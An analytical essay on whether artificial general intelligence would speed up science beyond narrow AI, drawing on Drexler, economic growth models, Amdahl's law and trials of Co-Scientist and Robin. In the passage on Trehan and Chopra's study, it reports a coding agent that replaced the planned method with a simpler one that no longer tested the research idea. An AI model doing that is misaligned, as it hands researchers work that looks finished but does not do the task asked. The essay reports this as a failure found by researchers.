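Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, envisions automating much more of research, but still sees no need for an AGI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future with a great many AI services, each of which does a bounded task. In his example, a superb translation service might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

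Some of these services would develop new services. If a laboratory wanted to find a rare type of cell in microscope images, one system would interpret the request and ask the biologists to clarify it. Others would propose, build and test designs, and still others would monitor the finished product and upgrade it when users complained. If this worked, it would largely resolve the worry that people can't build a new specialised system for every laboratory every week. Drexler expects human work to shift towards describing tasks and evaluating performance.

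He thinks an AGI agent would add nothing of compelling value to this. To improve itself, such an agent would have to be good at developing AI systems, and anyone with a machine that could do this could use it directly to build whatever service they wanted. They could also test the parts separately, compare competing versions, and have one system look for faults in another. All of this is harder with a single opaque agent.

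This argument is convincing as long as the work divides into bounded tasks. Drexler expected that defining new spaces to search would depend on human insight "for some time to come", and that is what a narrow system would have lacked in 1910. The blogger Scott Alexander raises a related doubt in his *Book Review* (2019) of the report. Some tasks, like planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people rely on common sense picked up from thousands of unrelated subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that this takes broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it works, but says a system with both would still be a service. That may be true, but such a service would have most of an AGI's breadth and lack only its independence. Alexander also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services, in which case they could arrive first.

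Drexler only partly supports the case for researchers with narrow AI. He agrees that nobody needs a unified AGI agent. But the AI services he describes would together eventually do the full range of human tasks, including AI research, better than people. This amounts to general intelligence spread over many systems under human direction, which goes far beyond a biologist using AlphaFold. Drexler also says that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that the services would make AGI easier to build.

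### Scientists who don't want autonomous research

Some scientists would keep people in charge of research even if machines could do it well. Mohammad Hosseini, who works in preventive medicine at Northwestern University, argues in Newsday that science doesn't need autonomous AI. He thinks it will improve health, as supporters claim, only if the systems follow human values, which people don't agree on and can't easily turn into code. He says supporters who expect it to cut costs leave out maintenance, environmental damage, human checking and redoing work after errors. As for speed, he expects a lot of low-quality output that people will have to sort through. He would prefer "AI in the loop", where people do the science and AI checks and strengthens it.

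Hosseini's main example of an urgent problem is climate change, where he says we already know what to do but lack the policies to do it. He may be right about that, but the example suits his argument. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease, and we won't find out through better policies alone.

Other scientists object to general-purpose models in particular. In Binz (2025), four groups of scientists debate the use of language models in research. One group, which includes the linguist Emily Bender, argues that people often misuse and overhype these models and should focus on more specialised tools that are easy to interpret. This is close to premise 2, except that specialised tools aren't always easy to interpret. Biologists trust AlphaFold mainly because it did so well in blind tests, and few of them could say how it arrived at a given structure. Another group sees no fundamental difference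 between working with a language model and a human collaborator.

The objections from astrophysics are more about what research is for. Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, accepts that language models can now design, carry out, write up and referee projects in the data-analysis part of the field, and assumes they will keep improving until they match people at it. He is uncomfortable when colleagues say that a model does something "better than a graduate student". He thinks students do research to learn, and that a supervisor who sees them as a way to get work done has misunderstood the job. He rejects both the policy of letting the models do everything, which he calls "let-them-cook", and the policy of banning them and punishing people who use them.

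*Large language models are not the problem* (2026) distinguishes automating astrophysics from augmenting astrophysicists. It objects that automation removes the human act of understanding, even if the results are right. It proposes, among other norms, that authors should be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers, whatever tools they used. This rule is sensible, but it could delay discoveries. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, a review, predicts that larger models will explore hypotheses too intricate or alien for human reasoning. If some of those hypotheses are true, a field that insists on explaining everything will get to them late or not at all.

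Rao (2026) is more optimistic in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*. Rao assumes that AI can write papers but can't do original astrophysics, and concludes that it will free astrophysicists from the paperwork to go back to making discoveries. Rao admits that the assumption is rather extreme, and Hogg's description of what the models already do makes it look doubtful.

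Hogg's argument doesn't depend on any such assumption, because it would still apply if an AGI could do all of astrophysics tomorrow. But it applies best to sciences like his own, which he says have no clinical value. Where a science can help patients, he thinks there might be "room for debate" about whether its results matter more than the development of the people who produce them. Someone with cancer probably wants the treatment regardless of who understood it first, and supporters of AGI expect the largest benefits in medicine.

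## How much an AGI no smarter than a human would add

The questioner on LessWrong replied that an AGI only as intelligent as a human would, by definition, be little better at finding the right questions. This is correct for one system compared with one scientist, if both work at the same speed and know the same things. A laboratory of ten that adds a researcher of ordinary ability, human or machine, gets roughly a tenth more work done.

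However, a system can be as intelligent as a human and still differ from one in how many copies of it run, how fast they run and how much they have read. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

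The "by definition" reply rules out only quality superintelligence. A mind of ordinary ability that ran fifty times faster than ours would do forty years of work in about ten months, and a company that could run one such mind could run as many as it had computers for. This is probably why the questioner found it so hard to draw the line between AGI and superintelligence. The questioner allowed that AGI might increase our capacity to search for the right questions, but saw no fundamental difference in that. The difference may be only one of degree, but it could still be very large.

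Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks what would happen if AI automated all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, without specifying how smart the AI would be. He calls this a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. His earlier definition, from 2016, appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a 2025 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones. It describes AI "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans", in developing a technology that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Neither definition requires the AI to be smarter than the scientists, but both require it to do all of the work. If people still have to do one of the functions, every copy of the AI has to wait for them.

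### Copies compared with new graduates

In a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that science has always depended on the supply of trained people, and that AI that can be copied could change this. Universities can train more researchers, but only up to a point, because the most able people tend to go into research first and a tenfold expansion would lower the average ability. If AI agents could do research by themselves, the limit would be the number of chips and data centres. A new copy of a trained system would also start out knowing whatever the original knew, while a human scientist takes decades to reach the frontier of a field.

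Smith gives an example from OpenAI, which used thousands of agents to study data on the mouse brain. Each agent took one disrupted gene, analysed how the cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's researchers estimated that people doing comparable work one gene at a time would need months to a year. This is a fairly good example of how running many copies of an AI can help, though a hundred biologists working in parallel would also have been much faster than that. The agents' findings helped to decide which experiments to do next, but somebody still had to do them.

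Copies could also help with what economists call the burden of knowledge. As humanity learns more, each person can know only a shrinking share of it, so researchers specialise more narrowly. Benjamin Jones, who wrote about this burden in a 2009 paper, thinks AI's ability to combine knowledge from many fields may be an essential advantage. An AGI could know more fields than any person without being better than a specialist in any of them. If it were no better than a good chemist at chemistry and no better than a good statistician at statistics, it could still notice something that both had missed because neither had read the other's journals.

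Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer a way to think about the value of breadth by treating a new idea as a combination of existing ones. If there are A existing ideas, there are 2^A − 1 ways to combine them, or about 10^30 for 100 ideas. No research team can look through that many, so the model gives the number a team can effectively search as ((2^A)^e − 1)/e, where e measures how well the team's search keeps up with the growing number of combinations. As e approaches zero, which is their assumption for human science, the formula shrinks to about 0.69 × A, or 69 combinations for 100 ideas. If AI raised e to 0.1, the team could effectively search 10,230.

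I assumed that increase, and nobody has measured e for an AI system. Agrawal and colleagues themselves warn that it is easy to produce explosive growth in models of this kind. Someone would also have to work out which of the 10,230 combinations were any good.

The evidence on whether today's AI tools broaden research is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that scientists who search with AI draw on more diverse earlier work, and one by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI use reduces the range of topics studied by nearly 5%.

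### The idea-production equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into new ideas. In the version that Jones and Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, it is

Q̇ = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Q is the stock of existing ideas, and Q̇ is the rate at which new ones arrive. R is research effort, which simple versions measure by the number of researchers, while Jones and Tonetti use the resources spent on research. The constant q sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of having more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice as many, for example because two groups race to make the same discovery. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if new ones are harder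 to find because the easy ones have already been found.

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and AGI adds the equivalent of 100,000 more. Research effort rises elevenfold. With λ = 0.75, an assumed value, the field produces about six times as many ideas (11^0.75 ≈ 6). This increase doesn't require the added workers to be smarter than the original researchers, though each contributes only about half as much as an original researcher did.

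About 10,000 copies could do the work of 100,000 researchers if they ran nonstop and thought twice as fast as a person. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time researcher works perhaps 1,800 of them, so a copy that never stops works almost five times as many hours. Doubling its speed makes it equal to almost ten researchers.

No one knows the right value of λ for copies. Jones and Tonetti set it to 1, which would make the gain elevenfold. With λ = 0.5, the gain would be only about 3.3-fold. Copies of one system may all have the same idea at the same moment, which would make λ lower than it is for people. But they could also tell each other immediately what they had tried, which people are bad at, especially when an experiment fails.

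Jones and Tonetti set φ to −2, so that doubling the stock of ideas cuts the output of the same research effort to a quarter. If the number of researchers would otherwise have stayed constant, the enlarged workforce works through the same increasingly hard problems in the same order, but six times faster. A treatment due in sixty years would arrive in ten. The stock of ideas at any distant date, however, would be only about 1.8 times what it would have been (the cube root of 6), because the larger workforce reaches the hard problems sooner. The ageing researcher, who wants treatments within one lifetime, should care about the sixfold speedup, while someone interested in the long-run state of the economy should care more about the size of the stock.

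### Why research needs more and more people

The negative φ comes from the finding by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, that research effort rose while research productivity fell sharply across industries, products and firms. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. David Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years.

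If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, a one-time elevenfold increase covers about 45 years of the increases needed. After that, the number of copies would have to keep doubling to prevent growth from slowing.

Bloom and colleagues use a demanding measure, though, counting research as equally productive only if the same number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage growth. Agrawal and colleagues point out that output per researcher can rise even while this measure falls, and they think this happened with computer chips. A 10% improvement to a modern chip adds far more components than a 10% improvement did in 1975. So a fall in this measure doesn't mean that today's scientists achieve less than earlier scientists did.

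Part of the decline may also come from a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people went into research first, so the average fell as the profession expanded. Smith's essay quotes their estimate that it has fallen by between 37% and 53%. This can't explain the whole decline, since halving average ability would only require twice as many researchers, and progress in chips required 18 times as many. But Ekerdt and Wu think it explains a substantial part, and they regard it as a temporary effect of the profession's expansion rather than a permanent feature of knowledge.

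If they are right, adding copies of an AGI would help more than the history of adding people suggests. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes that history as a puzzle in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Economic models predict that more researchers bring more growth, yet we have already added a great many and growth has been disappointing. The hundred-thousandth copy of an AGI would be exactly as able as the first, so the part of the disappointment that came from adding less able researchers wouldn't recur, though the part that came from harder problems would.

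### Choosing the best of many questions

More researchers can carry out more projects, but the bystander's guess was about choosing the right ones. A system with ordinary judgement might also choose better than a person by considering more options. A scientist might pick the most promising of ten possible projects, while an AGI might think of a thousand to pick from.

Suppose that the true worth of possible questions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the chooser can see it perfectly. The best of 10 random candidates will on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. So a hundred times as many candidates roughly doubles the gain.

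Nobody judges a question's worth perfectly. Suppose judged worth has a correlation of only 0.3 with true worth, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be guessing. The chooser then gets 0.3 times the gain from perfect judgement, which is about 0.46 standard deviations for the best-looking of 10 candidates and 0.97 for the best-looking of 1,000. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 with only ten candidates would give 0.92, almost as much as considering a hundred times as many. At a correlation of 0.3, even the best-looking of a million candidates would give about 1.46 on average, slightly less than the best of ten chosen with perfect judgement.

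These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show where the "by definition" reply is partly right. If an AGI judges questions no better than a person does, searching through more of them helps, but with rapidly diminishing returns, and a modest improvement in judgement would help as much as an enormous amount of extra searching.

Averaging the opinions of many copies of an AGI would probably improve on one copy's judgement less than averaging the opinions of independent judges would, because the copies have learned from the same data in the same way and probably make many of the same mistakes. If 100 judges' opinions each had a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, and their mistakes were independent, the average of their opinions would have a correlation of about 0.95. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes, so if the copies shared all their mistakes, a million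 of them would judge no better than one. A committee of human scientists with different educations may well do better than a much larger committee of copies.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. If a few questions, like the one that led to general relativity, are worth thousands of times more than the rest, then a large search is more valuable than calculated here, provided the chooser can recognise such a question. The 0.3 used here is not an estimate of how well AI systems judge research ideas, which has to be measured.

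### The steps that stay slow

Copies and speed help only with the steps that AI can do. If b is the share of a project's time that nothing can shorten, and everything else runs s times faster, then the whole project runs

1/(b + (1 − b)/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Take a ten-year project with b = 0.3 and s = 100. The three years spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover stay as they are, and the other seven years shrink to less than a month. The project runs about 3.3 times faster. Making the AI a hundred times faster again would hardly change this, because there is almost nothing left to save.

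This formula, usually cited to argue that AI will disappoint, also shows what AGI could add to narrow AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the project is waiting, 30% is calculation and 40% is human thinking, such as deciding what to test and working out what the results mean. A narrow tool that speeds up the calculation a hundredfold leaves b at 0.7, so the project runs only 1.4 times faster. An AGI no smarter than a person that also does the thinking a hundred times faster brings b down to 0.3 and the speed-up to 3.3, more than double the narrow tool's.

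A general-purpose model under human direction would fall in between. If it did three quarters of the thinking and people did the rest, the project would run about 2.5 times faster, which is most of the way to the AGI's result.

Smith expects AI to "eliminate the theory bottleneck", but one of his two examples suggests this may not save much time. He says Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the data existed. An AI that could theorize instantly would have saved that year, but not the time spent gathering the data. His other example, quantum theory, supports him better, since it took decades after Max Planck's first hypothesis to reach its modern form.

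Benjamin Jones generalizes this argument by letting a laboratory reallocate its money. About a third of research spending goes on things other than wages. If all the tasks behind that third became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, which would multiply progress by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. But much of that third goes on telescopes, buildings and chemicals, which intelligence can't replace. If AI could do only half of the tasks behind that third, infinite intelligence would speed up progress by just 44%.

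When AI takes over tasks from people, the speedup depends on the share it takes over. Infinitely productive AI would make progress at most 4 times faster if it took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, and up to 225 times faster if it took over 90%. Jones also calculates that for progress to be ten times faster, AI that takes over half of the human tasks would need practically infinite productivity, while a tenfold rise in machine productivity would be enough if it took over 80%.

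This favours a broad AGI of ordinary ability over a system that is brilliant at a few things. Jones measures productivity per dollar, so an AGI that does a task exactly as well as a person at a hundredth of the cost has a hundredfold advantage. But he counts everything human researchers do, including manual work. He concludes that if more than half of that work can't be done on a computer, even millions of fast geniuses in a data centre won't bring a tenfold acceleration.

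All these figures assume that slow tasks hold back fast ones about as strongly as in Amdahl's law. Jones shows why this matters with an example in which two equally important inputs start at 1 and one then grows without limit. If progress depends on their geometric mean (the square root of their product), it also grows without limit, but if it depends on their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller value, it never exceeds 2. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated this relationship from the records of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. Their study compared teams of different people, so the result may not apply to machines. But Jones also notes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, and economics has plainly not advanced that much faster.

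### What economists expect from it

Economists who accept much of this framework still disagree greatly about the results. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu with Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom and Tonetti. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.55% over ten years. In the same year, Jones considered growth of perhaps 10% a year, as a thought experiment about how much extinction risk such growth could justify, not as a forecast.

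Most of the gap comes from what each of them counts. Acemoglu counts the gains from AI doing existing tasks more cheaply, and leaves out any revolution in science because he thinks one is unlikely within ten years. Jones counts the ideas AI would produce. Because Acemoglu assumes that nothing like an AGI will arrive in time, his figure is hardly evidence about what one would do for research. Others get different answers even when they count the same gains he does. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, against less than 0.1 for Acemoglu.

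Jones has since become more cautious about timing. He and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. If machines improved at the rate they have in American business since 1950, people in 2060 would be only 13% richer than if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improved as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040, and incomes would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy. But both results rest on the same assumption about bottlenecks, so the difference between them comes from the speed of automation.

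Some people outside academic economics think even the fast scenario is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the growth rate in that scenario as 13% in 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because its writer expects earlier automation. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth.

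None of these forecasts measures scientific progress directly. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to national income and still be worth more to most people than several years of growth. But the forecasts depend on which tasks people will still have to do, and Charles Jones (2026) gives choosing questions as one example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A hundred thousand copies of a system that couldn't make those decisions would mostly have to wait for people to instruct them. An AGI in the sense used here could make them as well as a person, so it would remove that bottleneck without being any smarter than we are.

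## Whether AI can choose good research questions

Choosing a research question takes at least three abilities: producing candidates, judging which would succeed, and deciding which would matter if they did. The laboratory with the resistant bacterium used the first to think of its three possible projects. It would need the second to guess that a search for a new drug would run out of money before finding anything. It would need the third to decide whether helping today's hospital patients matters more than understanding resistance in general, a question no experiment can settle.

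A system could be good at one of these and poor at the others. The bystander on LessWrong was mostly talking about the second and third, but most of the published evidence is about the first.

### Producing candidates

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini language model. After a scientist types in a research goal, one agent drafts hypotheses, another checks them against the literature, and a third ranks them by comparing them in debates. A fourth rewrites the better ones, and the cycle repeats with feedback on why hypotheses won or lost the debates.

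In one test, the researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and had it look for any that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its thirty best suggestions to test in the laboratory, and three of the five harmed leukaemia cells. One of those three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, though Co-Scientist proposed it for newly diagnosed patients.

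The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It reached half its full effect at 10 nanomolar on one line of leukaemia cells, but needed 180 on a line of non-cancerous cells. Doctors want that kind of gap, but KIRA6 needed 144, 870 and 1,750 on the other three leukaemia lines, so two of the four tolerated the drug better than the non-cancerous cells did.

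Three hits out of five and one out of three are hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs picked by unaided oncologists would have worked. The task was also a search through a large but finite set of drugs and diseases, and people had decided what to search for.

The best-known test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London, who study how bacteria exchange genes. It concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. A virus that infects bacteria has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which determines the bacteria it can enter. The cf-PICIs can make heads but not tails, yet they turn up in many different species. Penadés and Costa asked Google's Co-Scientist how this happens. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the top-ranked one was that the heads attach to the tails of various viruses. The group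 had already reached the same conclusion through years of experiments but hadn't published it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check that nobody had accessed his computer.

The researchers chose this question, not Co-Scientist. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa says he first asked the system about an unsolved problem in his own field. It gave him five hypotheses that would have taken months to test, so Penadés suggested trying a question they had already answered. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the paper about the test, similarly explains that checking an AI's hypothesis can take decades. This was a sensible way to get a quick result, but it left the hardest part of choosing a question to the researchers,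 who already knew that the puzzle had an answer and that the answer was worth having.

Penadés's group had also published some of the clues. In 2023 it discovered that cf-PICIs make heads without tails and can't infect anything on their own, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Penadés says on the podcast that biologists had known for years that the tail determines the host, and that viruses often produce more tails than they need. From these facts, it is not a huge leap to guess that cf-PICIs borrow tails from different viruses.

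Yet the group didn't make that leap for years because they had assumed that whatever left a burst cell was already a complete, infectious particle. In fact, the heads come out without tails and pick up loose ones outside. Co-Scientist wasn't held back by this assumption, but it didn't work out the mechanism. Penadés says its answer gave only the final picture and lacked many of the new concepts in the group's paper. Costa's estimate of the benefit is fairly modest. In *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an overview for China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) quotes him comparing discovery to a 100-metre race in which the AI lets scientists start at the 30-metre mark.

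One of the other four explanations may be better evidence that AI can choose research questions than the famous one. Co-Scientist suggested that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. Penadés found this interesting enough that his laboratory began investigating it. This time the system had given experts a question they weren't already working on, although nobody knew at the time of the podcast whether the idea was right.

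The other system in *Nature*, Robin, has more control over what happens after the first hypothesis. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) explains how FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate science, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and the team tested ten. Robin analysed the results, found that one drug worked, and proposed an experiment to find out which genes the drug affected. The team ran the experiment, and Robin found increased activity in a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. It then used the results from the first ten drugs to suggest more, and the best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

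According to Rodriques and colleagues, Robin produced every hypothesis, chose every experiment and did all the data analysis, while people did only the physical work. Robin is therefore an example of AI choosing questions, at least the smaller ones that come up during a project. But people chose the disease and built the workflow that looks for treatments. The results come from cells in a dish, so nobody yet knows whether ripasudil helps patients with this disease.

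Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people still specified the problem, provided the data and defined success for several systems, including Robin. This is a bit unfair to Robin, which chose the experiments that produced its data, but they are right that people specified its problem. Their description fits Co-Scientist well.

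They also worry that AI systems all propose similar ideas. They gave 12 leading models from four providers hypothesis-generation tasks in two sciences, and the answers converged. They attribute this to the last stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer what is familiar, so the model learns to stay close to consensus. A model asked for new battery electrolytes, for example, may keep proposing materials from a few well-known families.

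Older models had this problem too. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 ideas on each of several topics and found only about 200 distinct ones per topic. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, drawing 200 random candidates instead of 4,000 lowers the best one only from about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean to about 2.7. The loss would be more serious if all 200 came from the same conventional part of the field, because the best question might not be there.

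But AI has sometimes suggested promising research directions. Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve tiny droplets of protein in cells, and 张 reports that Co-Scientist suggested sticking the droplets together instead, so that a cell could no longer read a cancer gene. The researchers hadn't considered the idea before and found it attractive, though that doesn't show it works.

### Judging which ideas will succeed

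According to Google DeepMind, "most scientists have no shortage of ideas," and the challenge is knowing which to pursue. If so, a system that only produces more ideas adds to the number scientists must choose among, which is already too large.

Co-Scientist judges its own hypotheses through its tournament, which gives each one an Elo rating, as in chess. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses. These improvements may be real, but they should be checked independently because Co-Scientist's own method produced the ratings.

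Gottweis and colleagues asked the experts about only 11 of the goals. The experts ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the average across all four systems has to be 2.5, so the experts preferred it only slightly. They rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these are opinions about how the ideas look on paper.

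Laboratory tests are better evidence. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. Google DeepMind reports that he chose two candidates himself and that Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his worked on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did, and they also helped the cells to regenerate. Five drugs are a very small sample, though. Even if Co-Scientist chose no better than Peltz, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that the two drugs that worked were both among its three. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison many times before concluding that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than he does.

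The most careful comparisons come from research on language models. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues had 49 researchers each write up an idea and had a model produce ideas on the same topics. After all the write-ups were put into the same style, 79 researchers scored them without knowing who had written which. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones, but scored slightly lower on feasibility.

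The same group then tested the ideas by having people carry them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received an idea at random, spent over 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Reviewers again scored the work blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. This erased the AI ideas' earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

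This was partly a failure of AI, but also of the human experts who had overrated its ideas. In the first study, when half of the reviewers picked out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed with them only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge managed about 53%. So neither people nor the models of 2024 were much good at judging ideas on paper, and an AGI that judged "as well as a capable person" would also often be wrong. This could reassure both the questioner on LessWrong and anyone who thinks a machine could do much better.

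Those models are long out of date, and newer attempts have had mixed results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, started with more than 135 machine learning papers and had AI agents combine them in pairs to get new ideas. Four ideas passed AI review and a check with the original papers' authors. The agents then tried to carry out all four, and three attempts failed. In one, training was taking too long, so the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one that no longer tested the idea. The fourth attempt became a paper at a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

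Trehan and Chopra list "weak scientific taste" among six causes of failure, but name it as a main cause for only one of the four attempts. The agents mostly failed to carry out their plans, so it is unclear whether the three abandoned ideas were bad. The models were also from 2025, and agents have since become much better at programming.

By July 2026, AI agents could do the programming for research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These authors may have judged harshly because they had already answered the questions in their own way, and two cases are too few to show how often such work would be rejected. Still, in both cases, having a good question and being able to run the experiments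 wasn't enough for the agents to produce results the original authors accepted.

Bisht and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Journals mostly publish successes, so a model trained on them gets few examples of promising ideas that failed, or of why researchers gave them up. They cite a study by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Byrnes considers knowing when to drop a line of thought central to invention.

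But researchers can supply missing data. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on their laboratory's unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would produce new crystals. Bisht and colleagues use this result to show what language models lack, but it also shows that a narrow system can be good at judging one kind of experiment if someone gives it a record of failures. Google DeepMind suggests that laboratories could let agents read their old notebooks, which might give general-purpose models some of the same advantage.

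None of this helps much when success would contradict everything in the record. Bisht and colleagues cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded it as an error. That seems likely, but most crystallographers also rejected it for years, and Shechtman did not receive his Nobel Prize until 2011. It mattered that one person among thousands disagreed, and a hundred thousand copies of the same model might all reject such a result.

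### Deciding which questions matter

An AI system that could predict perfectly which projects would succeed would still need to know which successes are worth having. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that this judgment can't be automated. "Science is not inherently valuable," he writes. People decide what counts as an important problem or a breakthrough according to their own values and needs. In his view, these choices come up all the time because researchers must divide limited time, money and attention between endless possibilities. Even people who agree on curing cancer have to choose which trials to run, since they can't run them all.

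Tan is right that somebody has to supply the values, but people can tell the system what they value, and a few such decisions can guide thousands of decisions about research. A health service might say that it wants as many extra years of healthy life as possible for each pound it spends. Whether research on one protein is likely to provide more of those years than research on another is then a factual question. Funders already do something like this when they announce a programme on dementia and leave scientists to propose the projects.

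Bisht and colleagues' main example mixes a question of values with a question of fact. They say that a system that designs battery materials inherits a human choice about whether to aim for high conductivity, stability, easy manufacture or recyclability. How much to care about recycling does depend on values, but a system that knew enough about batteries could work out which of these properties is currently holding them back.

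Stating values in advance is also difficult because, as Deutsch points out, scientists change their objectives as they go. Nobody could have asked for a quantum computer before somebody had thought of one. A system might get around this by learning what people value from their choices and applying it to new cases. Developers already train models on human preferences, but Bisht and colleagues blame this training for pulling ideas towards consensus. For example, a system that had learned in 1982 what crystallographers thought important would have learned to ignore Shechtman's results.

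Tan also argues that even an AI that chose well couldn't be held accountable for its choices. This is a good reason to have a person approve them, as a minister approves a plan that officials have written, but it doesn't show that the AI would choose badly. The approval means less if the person doesn't understand the plan well enough to reject it, and longer plans are harder to understand.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that "people still set our research priorities". It also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI would benefit from claiming more autonomy for its system, so it has little reason to make up the claim that people set the priorities. But it might have people set them because it wants to stay in control,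 so the statement doesn't show whether its models could do so.

Researchers' choice of questions may also depend on AI tools more than it appears to. Hao and colleagues found the nearly 5% narrowing of topics in a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million research papers. According to Bisht and colleagues' summary of the study, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't, but AI use reduced engagement between scientists by 22%.

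Bisht and colleagues think the narrowing happens because AI needs a lot of data and a number to optimise, so researchers drift towards problems that offer both. They compare it to the McNamara fallacy, which is measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. Each scientist's choice is reasonable, since the papers come faster and get cited, but as a result problems with little data get less attention.

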